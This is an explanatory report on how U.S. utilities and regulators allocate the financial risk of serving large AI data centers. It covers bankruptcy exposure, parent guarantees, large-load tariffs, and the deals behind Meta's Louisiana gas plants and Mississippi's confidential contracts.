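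The company whose demand fills a data center often has no contract with the utility. OpenAI, Oracle and the developer Related Digital announced a 1,383 MW data center in Saline Township, Michigan, in October 2025. The utility is DTE Electric, which serves more than a million customers in the Detroit area. In its application to the state commission, DTE Electric named its customer as Green Chile Ventures LLC, an Oracle subsidiary that plans to lease and operate the site.

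If the project works, OpenAI's customers pay OpenAI, OpenAI pays Oracle for computing, and Oracle's subsidiary, Green Chile Ventures, pays DTE. If OpenAI cuts its spending, Oracle can try to enforce its contract with OpenAI, but DTE can't enforce that contract. DTE can seek payment from Green Chile Ventures, and from Oracle only if Oracle has promised to pay its subsidiary's bills.

The contract looks strong. It runs for at least 19 years with an 80 percent minimum bill, and a customer that closes early owes up to ten years of minimum bills, according to the Michigan Public Service Commission's *MPSC approves DTE Electric energy contracts for data center with conditions* (2025). Even a solvent customer that left a 19-year contract after year 5 would owe minimum bills for at most ten of the remaining fourteen years. Commission chair Dan Scripps said the agreements require collateral up front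 and that the contract "doesn't assume the customer will stay financially solvent," according to Energy Connects' *Oracle and OpenAI Win Michigan Approval to Power New Data Center* (2025).

The Michigan Public Service Commission also ordered DTE to bear any cost of serving the site that it can't recover from Green Chile Ventures, so DTE's shareholders would absorb a loss before other customers do. But the public can't check how large that loss might be. In *Attorney General’s Efforts to Review DTE Data Center Contracts Rejected Again* (2026), Michigan Attorney General Dana Nessel's office complained that DTE had redacted the contracts so heavily that consumer advocates could not verify the collateral or exit-fee terms. Nessel also questioned whether DTE could serve as the financial backstop in place of adequate collateral from the customer. In March 2026 the commission refused to reopen the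 case.

Technology companies prefer to keep data center debt off their own books, so for many data centers they set up a special-purpose company, a separate legal entity that owns one project. It borrows the money, builds the data center and leases it to the technology company. Lawyers call such a company "bankruptcy remote" because its debts stay separate from those of the companies behind it. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *Financing the AI Infrastructure Boom* estimates that technology companies moved more than $120 billion of data center spending off their balance sheets this way in about eighteen months.

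Oracle's site for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, belongs to a special-purpose company that raised about $13 billion from the investment firm Blue Owl and the bank JPMorgan. Meta's Hyperion data center in Louisiana belongs to another such company, Beignet Investor, in which Blue Owl holds 80 percent and Meta 20 percent. Beignet raised $30 billion, including about $27 billion in loans. Meta promised the investors up to $28 billion if the data center's value falls below a set level.

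That promise protects the people who financed the building, but not a utility, unless the utility's own contract includes a guarantee from Meta. Google made a similar promise at a data center in Barker, New York, where the computing company Fluidstack is leasing space from TeraWulf, a former bitcoin miner. Google agreed to pay a termination fee or take over the leases if Fluidstack fails. The guarantee keeps rent flowing to TeraWulf and helps it pay its bills, but a power supplier would benefit only indirectly.

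A special-purpose company that signs a contract with a utility may own little except a building, and its lenders usually have first claim on the building. Creditors can ask a court to combine the company's assets with those of its backers, but courts rarely agree.

### What bankruptcy does to a power contract

In *The Bankruptcy Risks Inherent In AI Data Center Power Deals* (Law360, 2026), the lawyer Mark Sherrill writes that if AI data centers go bankrupt, the filers may well be subsidiaries and joint ventures, while the large technology companies behind them stay solvent.

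A bankruptcy filing stops most creditors from collecting old debts and gives the company time to choose which contracts to keep. If it keeps the power contract, it has to make up its missed payments and show that it can meet its future obligations. If it rejects the contract, it owes damages for everything it had promised, including the remaining minimum bills. The claim for those damages normally ranks as an ordinary unsecured debt, behind lenders with a claim on particular assets. In a data center, those assets can include the building, the chips and the contracts with computing customers. CoreWeave pledged its chips and customer contracts for one $7.5 billion loan.

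In the illustration, the bankrupt owner had promised another $748 million in minimum bills. Collateral covered $168 million, leaving the utility with a claim for the other $580 million. If unsecured creditors receive ten cents on the dollar, the utility collects $58 million, which saves each of its other customers $58.

Federal law also bars the utility from cutting off a customer just because the customer has filed for bankruptcy or hasn't paid its bills from before the filing. The utility can ask for a new deposit, and the court can decide how large it should be, but the deposit is meant to secure payment for future power and doesn't repay what the utility has already spent on equipment.

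If a data center goes bankrupt, a supplier with a negotiated power contract may be able to end it, but this isn't certain, according to Law360. If the supplier can't end the contract and buys some of the power on the market, it could lose money on every delivery when prices are high. Judges tend to see their job in a business bankruptcy as helping the company survive, so they may rule against the supplier if the data center has no other source of power. The supplier can appeal, but it may run short of cash before the appeal is over.

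These losses don't arise if the data center keeps running. When credit is available, a bankrupt company can usually borrow enough to operate while it reorganizes, and its power supplier may lose little. A new owner can also buy the site and take over the contract. The risk is greatest when a company goes bankrupt during an industry-wide credit shortage, because it can't borrow and a replacement is unlikely.

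One default can also cause others. Most data center loans contain cross-default clauses, which let a lender call a default because the borrower has defaulted on a different loan. According to Quinn Emanuel, a default on one of CoreWeave's loans could trigger defaults on the rest, which would make it harder for CoreWeave to pay its landlords. Similarly, if a site has its own power plant and one lender finances the plant and another the data center, a default on either loan can shut down both, as the law firm Ropes & Gray points out. The two lenders may then fight over the same equipment.

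### Why the guarantee matters more than the term

The contract lengths that utilities and developers like to announce are a poor guide to what a utility will collect from a bankrupt customer. In the illustration, if the special-purpose company had signed for the full 30 years and gone bankrupt after year 5, the utility would still collect only the $168 million in collateral, plus whatever the court awarded it. If the contract had run for only ten years but a solvent parent had guaranteed every payment, the utility would collect five more years of minimum bills, about $402 million, which is more than twice the collateral.

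A parent company's guarantee protects the utility because the parent is normally outside the subsidiary's bankruptcy. The subsidiary can reject the contract, but the utility can still demand the guaranteed amount directly from the parent. For a company such as Google or Microsoft, $402 million is a small expense, and there would be little to gain from a public fight with a utility it needs elsewhere.

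A guarantee's value depends heavily on its wording. It may have a cap far below the remaining minimum bills, or it may end when the owner sells the site. It also loses value if the guarantor's finances weaken during a fifteen- or twenty-year contract. Oracle has far more money than most data center developers, but by late 2025 it owed more than $130 billion and had made $248 billion in new lease commitments, according to Quinn Emanuel. Much of its expected income depends on OpenAI, which has agreed to buy $300 billion of computing from it. A guarantee from Oracle would therefore be weakest if OpenAI were in trouble, which is also when DTE would be most likely to need it. A utility can reduce this risk by requiring more collateral if the guarantor's credit rating falls, although a company in difficulty may not be able to provide it.

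Who absorbs the loss is disputed even when the customer is as rich as Google. Michigan's attorney general is challenging DTE's twenty-year contracts for a Google data center in Van Buren Township. Her office is asking for backstops from both Google and DTE to keep the cost from falling on existing customers, according to its statement in The Alpena News, *Nessel challenges MPSC approval of DTE’s Google data center contracts* (2026).

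Strict financial requirements also affect who can build. Huq (2025) reported for S&P Global that smaller developers often depend on their tenants for guarantees or letters of credit, which a tenant like Microsoft can easily provide but an AI startup may not be able to. DC BLOX, a developer in the Southeast, paused its plans in South Carolina over rising upfront costs. Its vice president, Bill Thomson, said large tenants wouldn't commit until the site had guaranteed power, while utilities wouldn't guarantee power without signed contracts. DC BLOX's lenders considered it too risky to promise minimum payments before a tenant had signed. Requiring a strong guarantor protects a utility's other customers but leaves more of the market to the few companies that can provide one.

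## What do large-load tariffs protect against?

When a utility negotiates privately with each data center, other customers' protection depends on how hard the utility bargains, and outsiders may never see the terms. A large-load tariff publishes one set of terms for all very large customers, and the state commission approves them before anyone signs. According to CoBank's *The state of large load rate design*, utilities now tend to start from a common template that aims to assign each large customer the costs it adds. Most of the template's terms address a specific way a power commitment can become stranded.

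### What each term does

A large-load tariff covers only customers that reach a size threshold. AEP Ohio sets the threshold at 25 MW. Indiana Michigan Power, another AEP company, sets it at 70 MW for one site or 150 MW across several sites. A developer could try to avoid the tariff by dividing a campus among several companies, each below the threshold, so AEP Ohio adds up the new loads of affiliated companies at one location.

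Upfront payments for engineering studies, as in Texas, discourage speculative and duplicate requests. Customers usually also pay in advance for the substation and short line that serve only their site, which keeps that equipment from becoming a stranded cost for anyone else.

The contract term sets how long the customer's obligations last, and a ramp schedule sets how quickly the customer must grow to its full reserved capacity. Without a ramp schedule, a customer could reserve 500 MW, open late and draw 50 MW for years. Some utilities count the ramp period as part of the contract term and others start the term afterwards, so two "12-year" contracts can differ in length by several years.

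With an 85 percent minimum bill, the 500 MW site in the earlier examples owes at least $102 million of its $120 million in yearly demand charges, even if the building is empty or its owner keeps running private gas plants after the site connects to the grid.

A customer could avoid most of a minimum bill by reserving less power, so tariffs also limit reductions. Indiana's commission must approve any cut of more than 20 percent. Tariffs charge an exit fee to customers that close their sites, and they require collateral so the utility can collect something if a customer goes bankrupt.

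### AEP Ohio's tariff and its shrinking queue

AEP Ohio delivers power in central Ohio and other parts of the state but doesn't own power plants. It had already stopped accepting new data center requests when it proposed a special tariff in 2024. The first version would have required customers to commit for ten years and pay for at least 90 percent of their forecast demand, up from 60 percent under the existing rules, according to Latitude Media's *The rules around data center cost allocation are getting clearer*. Large technology companies opposed it. In July 2025 the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio adopted a settlement that the utility had reached with the commission's staff, the state's consumer advocate and others (PUCO, 2025).

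The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy & Technical Analysis Survey* (2026) gives the most detailed summary of the final terms. Contracts last up to 12 years, including a ramp of up to four years. The minimum charge starts at 50 percent of contracted capacity, rises to 65, 80 and 90 percent over the next three years, then falls to 85 percent for the remaining eight. A customer that never draws any power would owe, over the whole contract, about 80 percent of what it would have owed if it had used its full contracted capacity from the first day.

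A customer must also post collateral worth half of its minimum charges for the full term, which equals nearly five years of full demand charges. The requirement is lower for a customer that S&P rates A- or better, that Moody's rates A3 or better, and whose cash exceeds ten times the collateral. The commission adopted these terms because other customers could face "significant rate shock" if AEP Ohio built the lines and the data centers never came.

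The tariff immediately tested how serious the developers were. Those already in the central Ohio queue had 45 days to request and pay for a formal study or go to the back of the line, according to the law firm Vorys. AEP Ohio's *DCT Load Study Letter* (2025) confirms that developers requested studies for 36 sites totaling 13,022.7 MW, down from a queue of more than 30,000 MW. After AEP Ohio presented its plans and the financial terms, developers had signed contracts for only 5,642 MW by February 2026, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further*.

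AEP Ohio said the tariff had filtered out "more speculative or uncertain" projects, according to the Marietta Times article *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026). That is probably true of many of them, since a developer with land, money and a tenant has little reason to give up its place in the queue over the study fee. But the drop in the queue doesn't establish how much of the missing 24,000 MW was speculative, because some developers may have taken workable projects to a state with easier terms.

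The Buckeye Institute, a free-market think tank in Ohio, makes this objection in *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026). It invokes the Ramsey rule, an economic principle that a company with large fixed costs should charge the smallest markups to the customers most likely to leave. Data centers can choose among Ohio, Indiana and Virginia, so on this view a 12-year commitment drives away customers who could have shared the cost of the grid. The New Mexico commission's staff assume the opposite, calling data centers "relatively price-insensitive."

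Events since then favor New Mexico's assumption, at least for the largest projects. AEP's contracts with large customers across all its states rose 22 percent to 84 GW by October 2026, mainly because of one 10.4 GW data center in Ohio, according to *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending* (Howland, 2026). Ohio's strict terms evidently didn't deter the developer, SB Energy. The contract also creates a new risk, because it reserves about as much power for one company as all of AEP Ohio's customers together have used at peak in recent years (8 to 10.5 GW).

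### From payment floor to demand forecast

AEP has also used the 85 percent minimum to forecast demand. In September 2025, AEP (2025) told PJM to expect 11.1 GW of data center demand in AEP Ohio's territory, which was 85 percent of the 13.0 GW for which developers had requested studies. But the 85 percent is what a customer has to pay for after signing a contract, and nobody had signed one yet. The contracts that followed came to about half of the forecast.

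Too high a forecast costs other customers money even if every data center honors its contract, because PJM uses forecasts to decide how much capacity to buy and which lines to approve. This is the basis of the Ohio manufacturers' complaint that AEP Ohio's forecast is still at least 3.3 GW too high, according to Energy Central's *Manufacturers say AEP Ohio still inflating data center demand after halving forecast*. The dispute has since gone to the state's supreme court, according to WOWO's *Data Center Energy Demand Dispute Heads to Ohio Supreme Court*.

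Tariff terms bind only the customers who sign, and a utility can still build for customers who haven't. In *Direct Testimony* to Kentucky's state commission in 2025, Lane Kollen, a witness for the attorney general and large industrial customers, opposed approving a new power plant, Mill Creek 6, unless the utilities first sold 85 percent of its capacity, or 548 MW, under their proposed tariff for very large users. That rule would shift some of the risk back to developers, who would have to sign before the utility could start building. It would also slow utilities that are already years behind demand.

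In August 2026, as data center demand grew, Ohio's regulators ordered AEP Ohio to add further protections for other customers (Ford 2026, *AEP Ohio Ordered to Protect Customers From Rising Energy Costs*).

### Three tariffs compared

Dominion's new rate class in Virginia, called GS-5, covers customers of at least 25 MW whose average use is at least 75 percent of their peak. Almost any data center meets these criteria. The table compares the main terms of GS-5 with those of the two AEP companies, mostly using the New Mexico commission's summaries.

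| | AEP Ohio | Indiana Michigan Power | Dominion GS-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | July 2025 | February 2025 | November 2025 |
| Threshold | 25 MW | 70 MW at one site, 150 MW across several | 25 MW |
| Contract | 12 years, including up to 4 of ramp | 12 years, after up to 5 of ramp | 14 years, including up to 4 of ramp |
| Minimum bill | 85% | 90%, or 80% in other accounts | 85% for lines, 60% for generation |
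| Exit fee | Due on closure or a failed ramp | 36 months of minimum charges | All remaining minimum charges |
| Collateral | Half of all minimum charges | 24 months of non-fuel bills | $1.5 million per MW |

The two figures for Indiana probably come from two stages of the same case. The utility first asked for 90 percent, and 80 percent appears to be the level it settled on with consumer advocates, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. All three utilities reduce or waive collateral for customers with strong credit.

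The exit fees differ more than the contract lengths do. An Indiana customer that closes after five years at full size owes three more years of minimum charges, although its contract has seven years left. A Dominion customer that closes after five years owes nine more years of minimum charges. Dominion reduces the fee if another customer takes over the capacity, so a departing company pays less when power is scarce, which is also when the utility needs the money least.

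In 2026 Pennsylvania's commission issued a model tariff as guidance for the state's utilities, each of which has to turn it into a tariff of its own. Because the state restructured its electricity industry, these tariffs can secure payment for lines and substations but not for power plants.

### How common these terms have become

Counts of large-load tariffs vary widely because researchers include different things. Latitude Media (2026) counted only tariffs written for data centers and found them at 25 utilities in 19 states. Eighteen of those utilities had filed in the previous two years, and the average minimum bill was 79 percent. The NC Clean Energy Technology Center's *Emerging Trends in Data Center Tariffs and Rate Design Across the U.S.* (2026) used a broader database that also includes general rules for large customers and covers cooperatives and public utilities. By November 2025,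 the database held 65 tariffs and service rules from 57 utilities in 33 states.

The best evidence on how tariff terms are changing comes from Berkeley Lab, a federal research laboratory, and the consulting firm Brattle. In 2026, their researchers repeated a January 2025 review, using a sample of 55 tariffs from a commercial tracker that listed 264 filings by August 17, according to Utility Dive (2026). They sorted the tariffs' terms into 18 types. Eight of these, including minimum bills, minimum contract lengths and collateral, appear in more than two-thirds of the tariffs, as they did before 2025.

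Five other terms are spreading: payment for studies, ramp schedules, exit fees, conditions on resizing a contract, and "hold harmless" clauses. Under a hold-harmless clause, the data center makes up the difference if its payments don't cover the actual cost of serving it. It is one of the few terms that address costs shifted to other customers by a data center that stays and pays its bills. Most of the others matter only when a customer arrives late, reduces its load or leaves.

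The median minimum contract length has grown from five years in tariffs proposed before 2025 to 12 years in later ones, according to the American Public Power Association (2026). Terms still vary widely. Entergy Louisiana's minimum is five years, while El Paso Electric has proposed 20, and size thresholds range from 0.3 MW to 150 MW. The protection a tariff gives therefore depends heavily on its terms.

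The New Mexico commission asked its staff what other states do when a utility builds for a large customer that never arrives. The staff compared large-load tariffs with other tools, such as securitization, in which a utility recovers its stranded investment through low-interest bonds backed by a charge on customers' bills. They concluded that the new tariffs were the "most potent" protection available. Securitization makes a loss cheaper, but customers still pay it, whereas a tariff can make the departing company pay. The conclusion is based on the tariffs' terms, because most of these tariffs are so new that utilities have rarely had to enforce them.

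### A model of one customer under GS-5

Bertolacini, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) at E3, an energy consulting firm, tried to quantify the protection in *Beyond the Headlines* by modeling a hypothetical 100 MW data center under Dominion's GS-5 rates. CloudHQ, a data center developer, paid for the study and reviewed it before publication, though E3 says the conclusions are its own.

The model compares what the data center pays with the extra cost of serving it, both in present value over the life of the equipment. In the base case, Dominion's grid has no spare capacity. PJM's market supplies 60 percent of the resources for the site, and new solar, wind, gas and batteries supply 10 percent each. The data center pays $836 million and costs $799 million to serve, so other customers gain $37 million.

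That gain would disappear if serving the site cost 5 percent more than E3 assumed. With cheaper power sources it rises to $166 million, and with more expensive ones it becomes a loss of $92 million. In the base case, the data center also passes only the weaker of the two tests that NRDC and the industry disagree over. It covers the costs it adds, but contributes just $37 million over several decades to the shared grid. The model leaves out the data center's effect on wholesale prices and regional transmission spending.

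E3 then considered a data center that never opens after Dominion has built everything for it. Other customers would lose $415 million under the old rates and $57 million under GS-5, a reduction of 86 percent. E3 spreads the remaining loss over all of Dominion's sales and gets about $0.000042 per kilowatt-hour, or about 50 cents a year for a household that uses 12,000 kilowatt-hours annually.

The 86 percent figure depends on two generous assumptions, that the customer pays its whole exit fee and that Dominion keeps the collateral as well. If a bankrupt customer paid nothing beyond its $150 million in collateral, the loss would be about $265 million. Collateral normally secures a debt, and Dominion's terms provide for returning it. If Dominion had to return the $150 million to a customer that had paid its exit fee in full, other customers would lose about $207 million, half of what they would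 lose without GS-5.

E3 also pessimistically assumes that nobody else ever uses the equipment. But the loss per household is small mainly because E3 models only one 100 MW site. If 5,000 MW of such sites failed together, the same arithmetic gives a loss of $25 a year per household, or about $90 if Dominion has to return the collateral.

### What an 85 percent floor leaves out

In the previous section's $1 billion example, the minimum bill was 85 percent of the full yearly cost of the equipment. Real tariffs usually set the minimum as a percentage of the customer's demand charges, which may recover much less than that. If the 500 MW site closes, an 85 percent minimum brings in $102 million a year against a fixed cost of $200 million in the first year, and other customers have to cover the remaining $98 million. Even a 100 percent minimum would leave them paying $80 million, so the utility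 would have to raise the demand charge itself to recover the full cost.

Dominion's lower floor for generation widens the gap. Suppose $8 of the site's $20 monthly demand charge pays for lines and $12 pays for power plants. GS-5 would then guarantee $6.80 for lines and $7.20 for power plants, or 70 percent of the total. A Dominion customer can also reduce its contracted capacity by 20 percent at no cost if it gives three years' notice, which would lower its guaranteed payment to 56 percent of the original demand charge. The customer can give up another 30 percent if someone else agrees to take that capacity.

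A lower floor for generation makes some sense because a power plant is easier to reuse than a substation. It makes less sense if many data centers leave at once, because the market price of power would then fall.

### After the last year of the contract

A GS-5 customer that stays past year 14 still owes minimum charges, but it no longer owes an exit fee if it leaves. Dominion's collateral also runs out after 14 years because the utility releases a fourteenth of it each year, while a plant with a 40-year life loses only a fortieth of its original value each year. For the 500 MW site, Dominion would start with $750 million in collateral against a $2 billion investment. It would hold about $480 million against $1.75 billion after five years, and nothing against $1.3 billion after 14 years.

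A 2025 Maryland bill would have required contracts of 20 years plus the ramp-up period, but it died in committee. Longer contracts are harder for developers to finance, especially if their own tenants sign for ten years or less.

Regulators could instead shorten the period over which the utility recovers the cost, so that the data center pays for its equipment before it can leave. Spreading $2 billion over 14 years would raise yearly depreciation from $50 million to $143 million, and the first year's fixed cost from $200 million to $293 million. The data center's rates would have to rise to match. If they didn't, other customers would pay the difference, and would pay it sooner. Chris Hansen, then a Colorado state representative, complained that faster depreciation of coal plants drives up bills, though utilities like it because they recover the full value.

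### Customers who signed earlier

New terms usually don't apply to old contracts. Under AEP Ohio's tariff, data centers that already had service or a signed agreement are exempt unless they expand by more than 25 MW, though that exemption could change in the utility's pending rate case, according to its *Data Center Tariff* page. GS-5's 14-year term, exit fee and collateral apply only to customers who sign on or after January 1, 2027, more than a year after Virginia's commission approved them. Dominion's minimum charges also apply to earlier customers, except those from before 2016, and existing customers can lower their contracted demand once without a penalty.

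Utilities and regulators have a fair reason for these exemptions, since companies invested on the terms they were offered. But Dominion's large existing data center business falls outside the new contract terms, and the delay between approval and the starting date gives developers a reason to sign before those terms apply. The tariffs offer the least protection against existing data centers closing, and the oldest are probably the most likely to close as their owners move to newer sites.

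### When the utility keeps the savings

Even a data center that stays, pays in full and costs little to serve may not lower anyone else's bill. Commissions set rates using the utility's costs and sales in one year, called the test year. Those rates stay in place until the next rate case, even if sales change.

In the earlier example with spare capacity, the 500 MW data center lowers other customers' average price from 11 cents to 10.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, but only once its payments are included in a rate case. If the data center arrives just after a rate case, the price stays at 11 cents and the utility keeps the $140 million surplus until the next one.

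The outcome could be worse if the utility does file a new case. Burgess (2026), in *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?*, accuses some utilities of combining updated costs with older, lower sales figures. In the example, the commission would then divide $2,340 million of costs, including $140 million for serving the data center, by the old 20 million MWh and set the price at 11.7 cents. The utility would also collect $280 million from the data center. A household using 12,000 kilowatt-hours would pay $168 a year more than if the cost and sales figures had come from the same year. Edward Burgess is a consultant who testifies in utility cases, and his opinion piece doesn't establish how many utilities do this. But a commission can check for the problem by asking which year each figure comes from.

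The new revenue a utility keeps isn't always a windfall. In the Kentucky case, Kollen explained that the utilities would use it to offset the lower return they earn on new investment until the commission resets their rates. Kollen recommended a separate charge for the new plant, so that customers' bills would reflect the plant's costs and the related revenue at the same time.

A large-load tariff can't fix this problem because it governs only what the data center pays the utility. Whether the utility passes any of that money on to households depends on the next rate case, and the utility usually decides when to file one.

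## Who carries the risk in negotiated deals, power purchase agreements and private plants?

Instead of taking service under a published tariff, a data center owner may negotiate its own contract with the utility, buy power from an independent generator, or build a private power plant. Negotiated contracts put other customers at the most risk, because the utility usually still builds the equipment and adds it to the rate base. When an independent generator or the data center's owner builds the plant, that company takes most of the loss if the data center closes, though other customers' bills can still rise.

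### Meta's contract in Louisiana

In October 2024, Entergy Louisiana applied to build three gas plants for a single customer, Meta's Hyperion data center. *Direct Testimony and Exhibits of Catherine Kunkel* (2025) gives the plants' capacity as 2,262 MW and their original budget as $3.2 billion. Kunkel, an energy consultant, testified for two nonprofit groups that opposed the plan.

The contract lasts 15 years, and Meta's side can extend it three times, by five years each time. Entergy designed the minimum monthly charges to cover the plants' yearly cost while the contract lasts. The contract starts before the plants open and ends in November 2041. Entergy scheduled two of the plants for December 2028 and the third for December 2029, so they will be 12 or 13 years into a 30-year depreciation period when the contract ends. If the original budget holds and the plants depreciate evenly, about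 $1.85 billion will still be unrecovered. Entergy's own witness estimated that other customers would then have to pay about 48 percent of the plants' 30-year cost, including the return.

Entergy sees this as an advantage. Larry Hand, a vice president at the company, told BizMagSB that if Meta leaves, Entergy will have "a gift paid for by Meta" to replace its aging plants. He called the contract close to a "no-regrets type of deal." The argument depends on Entergy needing four new gas units between 2041 and 2044. If Meta leaves in 2041, the three plants built for it can take the place of those units. Entergy calculates that customers would save more by not building the new units than they would still owe on Meta's plants.

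Kunkel found several weaknesses in this calculation. Entergy had no resource-planning model showing that it would need the four units, and if slower growth made two of them unnecessary, about half of the savings would disappear. Meta's side has to give only 12 months' notice that it won't renew, so it could wait until November 2040 to announce a 2041 departure. The first unit is due in August 2041 and takes about 40 months to build, so Entergy could have been building it for two and a half years before learning that it wasn't needed. If Meta renews once and leaves in 2046, Entergy will already have built all four. Kunkel was working for the plan's opponents, but her objections about timing follow from the contract's dates and don't depend on her forecasts.

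The state commission's consultant, Lane Sisung, took a milder view. He said it was possible but not likely that customers would have to pay for the plants after Meta left (Muller, 2025, *Entergy Louisiana gains regulatory approval for massive Meta power project*). The commission approved the plants four to one in August 2025.

The project has since more than tripled in size. In March 2026 Meta agreed to pay for seven more gas plants, bringing the total to ten plants and 7.5 GW, which would increase Louisiana's grid capacity by more than 30 percent, according to Fortune (2026). Entergy says the second agreement also includes about 240 miles of high-voltage lines. Singerman's *Data centers' AI boom spurs new natural gas power plans* (2026) puts the cost of Entergy's gas plants for Meta at $12.9 billion.

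Ten plants are much harder to reuse than three. Entergy's 2024 plan included four new units for the early 2040s, so most of the ten would have no planned unit to replace unless demand grows much faster than Entergy expected or it retires many more of its old plants. Cost overruns make the problem worse because other customers would have to cover any unpaid part. *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar as utility seeks approval for seven* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that one of the plants has already gone over its original budget.

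### What the commission required and what stayed secret

Under the settlement in Entergy Louisiana's *Joint Motion for Approval of Settlement Pursuant to Rule 57* (2025), the commission approved the gas plants but none of the terms of the Meta contract that was supposed to pay for them. The plants serve all of Entergy's customers. Entergy argued that the contract needed no approval because it applied an existing tariff, but the contract has a rider with important terms that the tariff lacks. Kunkel pointed out that Entergy's application cited the contract more than 200 times and that Entergy and Meta were still renegotiating it in March 2025, after Meta had increased its power request.

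The settlement does give other customers some protection. Meta's side pays in advance for its own substations and the lines that connect them. Entergy must obtain and enforce the parent company's guarantees. If the contract ends early, Entergy must ask the commission how to use the exit fee. Before it seeks approval for new plants that depend on Meta staying past 2041, it must find out whether Meta plans to renew. It must also tell the commission within 30 days about any material change to the contract.

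Having to tell the commission about a change is a much weaker requirement than having to ask permission. Entergy says it can amend the contract without the commission's consent. The commission could still rule an amendment imprudent and make shareholders pay for it, but only afterward. Logan Burke of the Alliance for Affordable Energy, a consumer group, told Muller that the commission hasn't historically forced Entergy to absorb losses.

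Some terms also favor the utility. The commission exempted the plants from competitive bidding. Entergy can hold back some of Meta's payments and credit them to rates later, and if that money runs out, Entergy may ask to recover any shortfall in its allowed return dollar for dollar. Customers also pay for some of the equipment from the start. Richland Today reports that Meta covers the plants for 15 years while all customers pay for other related infrastructure. By Kunkel's account, that infrastructure includes Entergy's share of a new transmission line and substation upgrades costing nearly $550 million.

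The public could see very little of the deal. Entergy blacked out the size of the data center's load and most of the financial results, even in its opponents' testimony. Every year it will report Meta's usage, demand and bills to the commission's staff, who must keep them confidential. Experts who signed confidentiality agreements could read the contract, and commission staff and outside groups sent Entergy over 1,400 requests for information. The commission then held a three-day hearing but didn't wait for its administrative law judge to make a recommendation. The commissioners voted unanimously to take up the case themselves, according to the Louisiana Public Service Commission's *August 20 2025 Minutes* (2025).

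Meta then moved 80 percent of the project to Beignet, the company backed by Blue Owl. In January 2026 the two nonprofit groups asked the commission to investigate. *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms, LLC* (2026), by their lawyer Susan Stevens Miller, notes that Beignet registered in Delaware on the day of the commission's vote. The motion argues that Meta can now leave its lease every four years, starting in 2033, and that its guarantee is no longer enforceable because Meta is no longer the parent of Laidley, which signed the power contract.

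The motion probably overstates both points. Meta's lease is with Beignet, and leaving it wouldn't end Laidley's 15-year contract with Entergy. Selling a subsidiary also doesn't normally release the guarantor, unless the guarantee's wording allows it. Entergy calls the power contract irrevocable and backed by a parent guarantee, according to 10/12 Industry Report's *Regulators say Meta data center ownership shift doesn't warrant investigation*. The commission's staff found no reason to act, and the commission refused to investigate in February, Reuters reported.

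But the motion also raises two problems that are harder to dismiss. First, Meta's guarantee has a cap, and beyond it Entergy could collect only from Laidley, whose new owner has no assets except the data center. Second, Sisung had recommended that Entergy obtain a legal opinion confirming that the guarantee binds Meta. Entergy told the commission it had one but, according to Miller, never filed it.

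The commission has since let Meta keep more information private. For the seven new plants, the nonprofits subpoenaed Meta's evidence for its power demand, jobs and economic impact. An administrative law judge recommended that Meta hand it over, but the commissioners rejected her recommendation three to one in August 2026, according to WRKF's *Louisiana PSC kills ruling that would force Meta to turn over key* (2026). Meta had argued that the information was irrelevant and could reveal proprietary technology. Its opponents went to court in October, according to Arbaje's *As Entergy pushes to fast-track 10 new gas plants for Meta* (2026).

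The new request is for more than 5 GW, the largest in the state's history. Meta has an interest in keeping its plans from competitors, but a commission that can't see the reasons for the forecast has little basis for judging how likely the plants are to become stranded.

### Mississippi's locked contracts

Entergy's sister company in Mississippi has even more freedom. *In the Dark* (Glaser Schoff, Havumaki and Whited, 2026), a report by the consulting firm Synapse for two environmental groups, describes the state's rules. A law passed in January 2024 lets a utility sign a contract with a large data center without the commission's approval. The contract is exempt from the public records law, and the commission can't alter it. If the contract charges the data center too little, the commission can't correct the division of costs in a later rate case.

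The law also exempts spending for these data centers from the usual 4 percent cap on yearly rate increases. If the utility later fails to get a permit, the law still treats construction costs as "used and useful." A commission elsewhere could use that test to make shareholders pay for an idle plant, as the Pennsylvania nuclear case showed.

Entergy Mississippi plans to spend $3.9 billion, about 84 percent of its current rate base, on gas and solar plants linked to data centers. Customers pay while the plants are still under construction. Glaser Schoff and colleagues estimate that households had paid about $38 million by March 2026 and would have paid $74 million by the end of the year.

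These figures don't prove that households are subsidizing Amazon, Entergy's largest data center customer in the state, because they include what households pay toward the plants but don't subtract whatever Amazon's payments save them elsewhere. Entergy claims that its Mississippi customers will save $1.3 billion from building the plants sooner, $700 million on fuel, and $300 million on grid improvements. Its witness testified that rates would have gone up in 2026 without an adjustment for large customers' revenue. Haley Fisackerly, the company's chief executive, says that charging customers during construction also saves them about $400 million in financing costs.

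Synapse couldn't check the savings because Entergy hasn't published the calculations. The result depends mostly on whether Entergy assumes it would have built the plants without the data centers, and outsiders can't tell which assumption it made without seeing its work. In the earlier example, the 500 MW data center cost other customers $60 million a year because the utility had to build for it. If the utility claims it would have built the same plant anyway, that cost becomes a $140 million benefit.

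### Do secret contracts hide subsidies?

Martin and Peskoe argue that they often do. Their review of nearly 50 commission proceedings on data center rates, 40 of which concerned special contracts, found that commissions frequently approved the contracts in short orders with little analysis. Rate cases attract lawyers and experts for many customers, but few outsiders take part in special contract cases, because these cases are expensive to fight and the contract affects other customers only indirectly, when the utility tries to recover the shortfall in its next rate case. Commissions also tend to grant requests for secrecy, so potential critics can't estimate how much is at stake.

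Utilities may have a reason to undercharge data centers, because they earn a return on the new plant and may compete with other utilities for the same customers. Commissioners also face political pressure, especially if the governor has already announced the project.

In the study's clearest example, which involves a different kind of customer, Duke Energy offered a large customer a new contract with a $325 million discount when it faced competition from a more efficient power plant. Internal documents described a plan to "shift the cost of the discount" to other customers. The documents became public only because the competing developer sued Duke under antitrust law.

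This is good evidence that utilities can hide subsidies and sometimes want to. It doesn't show how many data center contracts contain a subsidy or how large the subsidies are. Martin and Peskoe didn't measure the shortfall in the contracts they reviewed, which secrecy would have made very difficult. They acknowledge that a utility could overcharge a rich data center to lower everyone else's rates, though they doubt that price would attract many customers.

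Utilities reply that large customers cover their own costs and help pay for the rest of the grid. They also defend keeping contract terms secret. Entergy told Louisiana's commission that publishing its confidential terms could harm its customers as well as the company. A utility that reveals the low price it gave one data center may have trouble getting a higher price from the next. But secrecy also prevents anyone outside the case from confirming the savings utilities promise, which weakens their first argument.

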